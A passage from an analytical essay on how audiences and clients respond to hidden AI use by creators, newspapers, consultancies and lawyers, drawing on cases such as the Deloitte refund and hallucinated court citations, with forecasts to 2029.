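The soul singer Sienna Rose is a weaker case, because nobody has admitted using AI. The BBC's *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026) reports that Deezer's detector flagged many of her songs as AI-generated. Rose had also uploaded at least 45 tracks in ten weeks, and had no videos or record of playing live. The BBC said she might be a real person who avoids attention. Some fans were dismayed anyway. One who had liked the songs agreed with a comment that "once you know then it sounds soulless".

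The BBC estimated that Rose's music was earning about £2,000 a week in royalties, and such an act costs almost nothing to launch. Unlike Green, the owner of an invented singer who becomes notorious can start again under a new name, as the romance writer Coral Hart can.

### Did the audience leave?

Most of a creator's audience never posts on Reddit, so the outrage may come from a small group while everyone else keeps listening. Some evidence supports this. About a third of the people in Luminate's survey were indifferent to AI music, and Plagiarism Today expects the dispute to hardly affect Green's career.

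The poet Telisha "Nikki" Jones has done well by being open about using AI. She turns her words into R&B songs with the music generator Suno and releases them as Xania Monet. RNZ's *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut* reports that Monet was the first known AI artist to reach a Billboard radio chart. After a bidding war, Jones signed a record deal that DW puts at $3 million. The total in Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* covers Spotify and YouTube, and the software company Kapwing estimated it from streaming and follower figures.

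Surveys suggest that more people dislike AI than the number of angry posts implies. In Luminate's survey, net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, because some people's views changed from positive to negative. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which half of American consumers preferred brands that avoid generative AI in their advertising and content. But surveys have been a poor guide to spending on work by strangers, and may be here too.

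Audience figures from before and after an exposure would be better evidence, but few exist:

| Act or book | Before | After | What else could explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Velvet Sundown | 1.4 million monthly listeners, summer 2025 | About 400,000, September 2025 | Curiosity faded, or playlists dropped the songs |
| Sienna Rose (AI use unconfirmed) | Nearly 3 million monthly listeners, January 2026 | About 438,000, September 2026 | Viral hits fade anyway |
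| *Shy Girl* | 1,800 British copies | None | Hachette withdrew it |
| Hank Green | About 32 million subscribers | No published comparison | Green paused a channel himself |

The band's peak figure comes from Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* and its later figure from UPM. Both of Rose's figures come from RouteNote (2026), a music distributor. The falls of 71% and 85% probably overstate the effect of exposure, because Spotify counts anyone who plays a song once in 28 days as a monthly listener. Louder's *The ‘popularity’ of an AI-generated rock band was inevitable* calls the band's numbers shallow, and many of its listeners had only heard the songs in a playlist.

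A fair test would compare each act with a human one that went viral in the same month, but nobody seems to have done this. Suppose a similar human singer would have kept 40% (an invented figure) of a peak audience of 3 million after eight months, or 1.2 million listeners. Exposure could then explain only the further drop from 1.2 million to 438,000, which would still be a heavy loss of 64%.

Hundreds of thousands of people still played The Velvet Sundown after the project disclosed its use of AI on its Spotify page. Presumably some didn't care and others never read the page.

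A song can also keep its audience when a human singer replaces its AI vocal. The dance act Haven used an AI clone of Jorja Smith's voice on the track "Run", which streaming services removed after copyright complaints. Haven recorded it again with a human singer, and by January 2026 the new version had reached the UK Top 10, evidently because listeners liked the tune.

Musicians can also answer doubts by performing. In 2026 Wired called the excitement around the band Geese a "psyop", after a marketing agency described using fake fan accounts to promote artists. The dispute was about the band's fans, not AI music. NPR's *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (2026) reports that Geese went on to sell out its biggest headlining tour. Sienna Rose can't answer doubts this way, and the closest a novelist can come is to show drafts.

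Even if most fans would stay, a named author can lose a deal, as Falade did before the public had read any of the book. So the penalty for exposure depends on how nervous publishers, labels and sponsors are, as well as on how many customers leave.

### Why readers forgive ghostwriters

Buyers of celebrity memoirs can pay for a connection to a particular person through that person's story, even if someone else writes it. Prince Harry's *Spare* (2023) sold more than 1.4 million copies in English on its first day, although newspapers had long since named J. R. Moehringer as its ghostwriter.

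Lived experience explains this well. Harry had lived the life in the book, and another writer's help with the prose didn't make it less his. It also explains the downfall of JT LeRoy, supposedly a young man who had survived a childhood of prostitution and abuse. Laura Albert, an older woman, had invented LeRoy and written his admired novels. In 2007 a New York jury found that Albert had defrauded a film company by signing a contract in LeRoy's name. LeRoy's books were labelled as fiction, but many readers had valued them because they believed the author had lived something similar.

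But lived experience doesn't explain why readers accept Elena Ferrante. Nobody has confirmed who writes under that pen name, and readers know almost nothing certain about the author's life. When a journalist claimed in 2016 to have identified her from financial records, many readers were angry with the journalist. Ferrante had never offered them a biography, so they had no reason to feel cheated. They do assume that a person wrote the novels, though, and that would be false if the author were an AI.

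Taking responsibility for the words matters too, but it isn't enough. Harry stood behind everything in *Spare*, and readers could hold him to it. Green also took full responsibility for his videos but still faced a backlash.

Effort is the least useful of the three here, even though readers in the label experiments gave lower ratings to work that seemed to have taken less of it. Harry did little of the work of writing, and Monet's listeners know that software does the singing, but few people seem to hold this against either of them.

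The best way to distinguish these cases is by whether the hidden helper replaced what buyers expected from the named person. Buyers expect a celebrity's memoir to offer that person's life, a science presenter to understand the subject, and a singer to provide the voice. Advertising from before any exposure can show what buyers were led to expect, without guesswork after the fact. If it promotes the maker's past, voice or way of thinking, hidden AI in that part of the work should do the maker a lot of harm when exposed.

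This suggests that a celebrity memoir drafted by AI from 50 hours of interviews would anger fewer readers than an AI-written novel published under a literary author's name. The worse prospects for AI memoirs described earlier apply to unknown writers, because readers buy their books for the writing as well as the life story. The celebrity's publisher would still have the copyright problem. A ghostwriter like Moehringer also draws out stories that the celebrity might not think to tell.

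Devoted fans can forgive undisclosed help with writing. The YouTuber Zoe Sugg, known as Zoella, published the novel *Girl Online* in November 2014. It sold more than 78,000 copies in its first week, a British record for a debut novel. Within weeks Penguin admitted that she hadn't written it alone. Despite loud criticism, Penguin published two sequels. Sugg's fans may have cared more about owning something of hers than about her prose, in which case their strong connection to her protected sales. Her helper was human, though, and nobody knows whether the same fans would have forgiven the use of a chatbot.

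### Forecast

Using AI for research without disclosing it will probably become normal among named creators, despite what happened to Green, because it leaves few traces and many of their colleagues do it. There is about a 65% chance that audiences will tolerate it at the end of 2029.

There is only about a 15% chance that by the end of 2029 the market will tolerate undisclosed AI production under the name of a well-known author, singer or host. This covers a novelist's prose, a singer's lead vocals and a host's own words, but not invented acts such as The Velvet Sundown or the prose of celebrity memoirs. The forecast would be wrong if, by that date, audiences had learned that several well-known people had hidden AI production of this kind, their publishers, labels or networks had kept them on, and their next works had sold about as well as their previous ones.

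## Journalism, consulting and legal work

A shopkeeper who pays a lawyer $3,000 to review a lease wants a particular person, as podcast listeners do, but for accountability rather than company. The advice is a credence good because the shopkeeper can't tell whether clause 14 is safe and may not find out for ten years. Part of the fee pays for a lawyer who has to answer to the client, an insurer and perhaps a disciplinary panel if the clause turns out to be ruinous.

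Newspapers and consulting firms both sell information that their customers can't easily check. Readers can't ring a minister to confirm a quotation, and a government department that could easily check a consultant's review probably wouldn't have commissioned one. Mistakes also do more harm than they do in entertainment. A dull AI song wastes three minutes, but a false story can ruin someone's reputation, and an invented precedent can lose a lawsuit.

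Clients and courts object much less to AI that professionals use while preparing their work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Firms aren't apologising for this. Problems arise when unchecked output reaches a reader, a client or a judge.

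### AI text in the local paper

The most detailed count of AI use in journalism comes from Jenna Russell and colleagues, in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram classified about 5% as AI-generated and another 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The mixed category could include a reporter's article with a few paragraphs polished by AI.

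AI use varied a great deal between papers and subjects:

| Articles | AI use detected |
|---|---|
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller papers | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |

Owners differed too. Pangram detected AI in over 15% of articles at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and in under 1% at Hearst's.

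The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under conditions, and two had banned it.

The researchers also checked the facts in 100 AI-generated articles and 100 human ones. They found at least one made-up claim in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones, including fabricated quotations and wrong statistics. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 4,000 AI-generated articles and 8,500 human ones would contain a false claim, because people wrote so many more articles. Some of the difference in rates may reflect which newspapers use AI, since those too short-staffed to write their own stories are probably also too short-staffed to check them.

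In the summer of 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces at the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Guest contributors, such as politicians and chief executives, wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, while veteran columnists hardly used AI. Speechwriters may already have been writing senators' articles, so readers may lose less when a senator uses AI than when a columnist does.

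Since the papers rarely told readers, the lack of protest is better evidence of ignorance than of indifference.

### Reporters nobody could find

In September 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto online magazine The Local, asked freelancers for stories about private health care. A writer using the name Victoria Goldiee proposed one about "membership medicine" and included quotations from interviews she said she had already done. After Hune-Brown and his colleagues decided to commission the story, he contacted one of the people quoted, the physician Danielle Martin, who had never heard of the writer.

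Hune-Brown then checked Goldiee's published work by writing to the people in it. A law professor quoted in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland and several designers quoted in the home design magazine Dwell hadn't spoken to her. When Hune-Brown raised the professor's denial on a phone call, Goldiee hung up. Afterwards, Dwell retracted its article, the Scottish journal apologised to its readers, and The Guardian took down a personal essay pending review.

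There is strong evidence that quotations were invented, but the evidence that AI invented them is weaker because it rests on the style of the writing. A publicist did confirm that one of her interviews, with the actor Nico Santos, took place.

The quotations got past editors because they sounded right. The Scottish journal's editor said they were what he would have expected those people to say. One expert quoted in Dwell couldn't remember being interviewed but was happy to leave the words in print. Checking each quotation would have taken one email. Dwell's rates started at 50 cents a word, or $500 for a 1,000-word article, which is much better hourly pay for a writer who prompts an AI than for one who interviews ten designers.

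Honest newcomers are harmed as well. After the investigation, Hune-Brown couldn't face searching the remaining pitches for promising young writers. The Tyee (2026), another Canadian outlet, received a flurry of suspicious pitches and worried about the effect on new and underrepresented writers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* describes the same influx at science magazines. Editors retreat to writers they already know, and honest newcomers lose out as honest sellers do in Akerlof's used-car market.

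Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such incidents, *AI in journalism*, for the British trade publication Press Gazette. Editors often caught invented writers through ordinary paperwork. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a columnist when the name on an invoice didn't match the byline, and Wired had caught the supposed freelancer "Margaux Blanchard" the same way. At least six publications removed work under that name. Another editor, Jacob Furedi, had exposed Blanchard after receiving a pitch about a secretive Colorado training ground for death investigators and checking whether the place existed.

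Outlets have also taken down work by real writers who broke their rules. The Australian site Crikey removed a series because the writer had used ChatGPT while editing it, against the site's policy. Tobitt mentions no false claims in that case, so newsrooms can punish AI use that did readers no visible harm. The list includes only scandals and mistakes, so we can't tell from it how often newsrooms overlook such use.

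Other fabrications were meant to get money from readers. Waugh (2026), in *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*, investigated four prolific finance writers whose publishers could not confirm their identities. Several had promoted cryptocurrencies linked to a public relations agency, including one that collapsed and lost investors money. Sources can be invented too. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found that an art materials website had supplied the press with an expert who didn't exist.

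A news site can still publish heavily AI-assisted journalism under a byline. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one name on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026, mostly rewritten from other outlets' reporting. The byline had no photograph, biography or email address. Quartz's newsletters, however, seem to contain original journalism. Its owner has apparently decided that AI can produce the free rewrites but that newsletter subscribers expect reporting.

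### What happens when newspapers tell readers

Disclosing AI use generally lowers trust. In surveys that Russell and colleagues cite, 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident in an article if they knew AI had written it. In another 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents were comfortable with AI-generated news, and 30% with news that people and AI had made together.

Experiments agree that readers trust news less when a label attributes it to AI. In one that Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon published in 2025, the label lowered trust even though readers didn't find the articles less accurate or less fair. The loss largely disappeared when the article also listed its sources. This suggests that readers wanted a way to check the story, and that publishers can reduce this loss by listing sources.

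Attitudes toward AI aren't obviously improving. Pachal (2026), in *Every new AI launch is making the backlash worse*, cites a Bentley-Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good rose from 31% in 2024 to 39% in 2026. Some outlets now advertise their human staff, including The Tyee, which has banned AI from its journalism, and The Local, which promises that real people write and edit its stories.

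A publisher thus has a reason to keep quiet about AI, even though laboratory evidence suggests that people lose more trust when someone else exposes its use than when the user discloses it. Pachal argues that newsrooms need a named person whom readers can hold accountable more than they need a disclosure policy. That fits the European rule that lets a publisher omit the label after a proper human review. But a byline helps only if readers can reach the person it names. Readers had no way to contact the prolific Quartz byline, so it gave them little more accountability than "staff writer" would.

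### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department published the report in July 2025. The next month a journalist passed on a welfare academic's complaint that the report cited books and articles that didn't exist. The academic also pointed out that Deloitte had cited a real article under the wrong title to support its design principles, even though the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Fortune (2025) identifies the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University.

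*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes a report containing three nonexistent academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The department had paid for expert advice and had not noticed these errors itself.

Letters later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that it objected to AI use that Deloitte had not disclosed. The department had agreed in advance that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had not told it that staff also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. When the errors came to light, Deloitte staff apologised for poorly transcribed references without mentioning AI. Deloitte disclosed the AI use in a letter to a different department, in which it wrote that the employment department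 knew the cause of the errors.

Tania Rishniw, the employment department's deputy secretary, replied that "at no point" had anyone told the department that AI was to blame, and asked Deloitte to correct the record. She also demanded that Deloitte return the last instalment, A$97,587.11, because the report had fallen short of professional standards and Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

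CFO Dive reports that Deloitte paid the refund. It was about 22% of the contract, and the department said that the substance of the review still stood. Rishniw gave both the errors and the concealment as reasons for the sum, so nobody can say how much of it was for each. The agreed use of AI on the code caused no dispute, which suggests that the client had little objection to AI as such. In the corrected report, Deloitte added a note about the AI it had used on the code. Its letter listing the changes mentions no similar note about the citations.

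KPMG, one of Deloitte's main rivals, was also embarrassed in June 2026, when Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that the firm's publication was full of AI hallucinations, which are plausible details a model has made up.

Clients can demand disclosure in the contract. The British government suggested in 2024 that departments ask bidders how they use AI, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for suppliers who use it in their work. Both are optional for buyers, and private clients' contracts are mostly secret, so it is hard to say how common such terms have become since the Deloitte case.

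### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a federal judge in New York, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of decisions about AI hallucinations in court documents. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

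The number of new cases has since begun to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI. Some of the recent fall may be temporary, because a decision can take time to reach the database.

Most of the people responsible aren't lawyers. Hicks counts lawyers as responsible in more than 800 of over 2,000 decisions. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a smaller list of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents, provisionally attributes 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. People who represent themselves have no professional licence to lose, and many use AI because they can't get a lawyer.

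Penalties for lawyers vary widely, and how a lawyer behaves after being caught seems to matter. A New York federal judge ended one lawyer's case and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in another lawyer's filings, and Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that the lawyer was fined and referred to the state bar.

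A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

### Courts ask for accuracy

Courts have mostly focused on whether filings are accurate. Florida now requires filings to include a verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Nebraska's Supreme Court took the same approach on 4 December 2026, in a criminal appeal whose brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer denied that generative AI had written the passage, and the court never established where the cases came from. It still struck the citations and the arguments that relied on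 them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) notes that Nebraska lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

Some courts want AI use disclosed. Canada's Federal Court asks for a declaration when a document contains AI-generated content, and individual American judges have issued similar orders since 2023. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered requiring a certification about AI use but dropped the proposal in 2024.

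Witness statements are an exception because accuracy isn't enough, and a court needs the witness's own account. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the most tear-jerking statement possible. The Court of Appeal left the offender's sentence unchanged but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A more accurate AI wouldn't have solved this problem, and it wouldn't solve the same problem in a memoir.

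### What remains when AI stops inventing things

People who object to hidden AI in professional work usually complain that the content is false, that nobody exercised judgement, or that the client paid human rates for cheap work. Better AI affects each complaint differently.

| Objection | Example | As AI becomes more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| False content | A brief cites a case that doesn't exist | Weakens |
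| Missing judgement | A brief concedes a point the client could have won | Weakens more slowly |
| Overpayment | A lawyer bills ten hours for two hours' work | Grows |

The falling number of hallucination cases is early evidence that the complaint about false content is weakening. But as crude errors become rarer, the remaining ones are harder to see. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer corrected an AI-revised brief by removing the quotation marks from invented quotations, but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. A judge can use free software to check whether a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to learn whether it supports the argument.

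Judgement is harder to test than accuracy. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these faults could still have correct citations throughout. Given AI's recent progress, it may well overcome this weakness before the end of 2029, so it would be rash for a profession to rely on the weakness lasting.

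The overpayment complaint would remain even if the AI were flawless. Suppose a brief takes ten hours to write without AI, and the lawyer charges $400 an hour. With AI, the lawyer spends 15 minutes giving instructions and two hours checking the draft, which comes to $900. A lawyer who still bills $4,000 has overcharged by $3,100. If better AI cuts the checking to one hour, the overcharge rises to $3,500. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for the time they spend instructing the tool and reviewing its work, but not for the hours it saved.

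### If clients care only about results

Some will argue that a client who gets an accurate report or a winning brief has nothing to complain about, and there is evidence for this view. The Australian department allowed AI for the code analysis, and most clients in Hwang and colleagues' survey of freelancing encouraged AI use.

The reply works best when the client can judge the result, because clients who can't have to care about how the work was done. A company that wins its lawsuit knows it won, although it can't tell whether a better brief would have won sooner. The Australian department couldn't tell whether its review was sound, so it relied on Deloitte's process and name.

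They also pay for someone to bear the cost of a mistake. Let *a* be the price of an AI report that nobody has checked, *e* its chance of a serious error, *L* the loss from such an error, *d* the chance of an error after a firm has checked the work, and *s* the share of the loss that the firm would cover. A client who cares only about money should pay the firm at most

*a* + [*e* − (1 − *s*) × *d*] × *L*

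Suppose an unchecked report costs $2,000 and has a 10% chance of an error that would cost the client $500,000. A firm that cuts the chance to 1% and covers half of any loss is worth up to $49,500 to the client. If better AI then cuts the unchecked error rate to 1%, and the firm's checks reduce it to 0.5%, the firm is worth at most $5,750. The client still values the firm's responsibility for errors, but much less, because errors are rarer. These numbers are invented and leave out what a minister might pay to be able to tell parliament that a well-known firm had approved the decision.

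A client who cares only about results still has a strong reason to want to know whether a firm used AI, because that changes the fair price. Hiding the use of AI lets the firm keep charging the old fee. The discount that firms fear comes more from bargaining than from clients' dislike of AI.

Competition could remove this motive for secrecy. If rival firms offered the same checked report for $6,000, nobody could charge $49,500 for it, and a firm would lose little by explaining how it produced the report. Fixed fees would also help, because the client would agree to a price for the job and the number of hours would matter less. Secrecy should last longest where clients rarely compare prices, or where a prestigious name matters more than the report.

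### Forecasts

There is about a 75% chance that the market for local and rewritten news will still tolerate undisclosed AI production at the end of 2029, as long as the articles are accurate. This forecast would be wrong if a large newspaper group lost many subscribers or advertisers over accurate AI articles and stopped publishing them. For investigations, interviews and columns under a journalist's own name, the chance of such tolerance is about 20%. That estimate would be too low if several well-known journalists kept their jobs and readers after it became known that AI had written such work. Editors will almost certainly keep removing articles by invented reporters whenever they find them.

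There is about a 50% chance that consulting clients will tolerate undisclosed AI production of accurate, properly reviewed reports at the end of 2029. Governments will probably be stricter than private companies because their contracts and letters can become public. The forecast would be wrong if, by then, several large clients had recovered fees or dropped a firm over hidden AI use in reports without serious errors.

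There is about an 85% chance that at the end of 2029 most American courts will still accept accurate, lawyer-checked briefs written by AI without requiring disclosure. A national rule requiring lawyers to declare AI drafting would prove this wrong. There is only about a 10% chance that clients will tolerate hourly bills for time that AI saved. That estimate would be too low if audits of legal bills exposed the practice at several large firms and their clients neither demanded refunds nor moved their work elsewhere.
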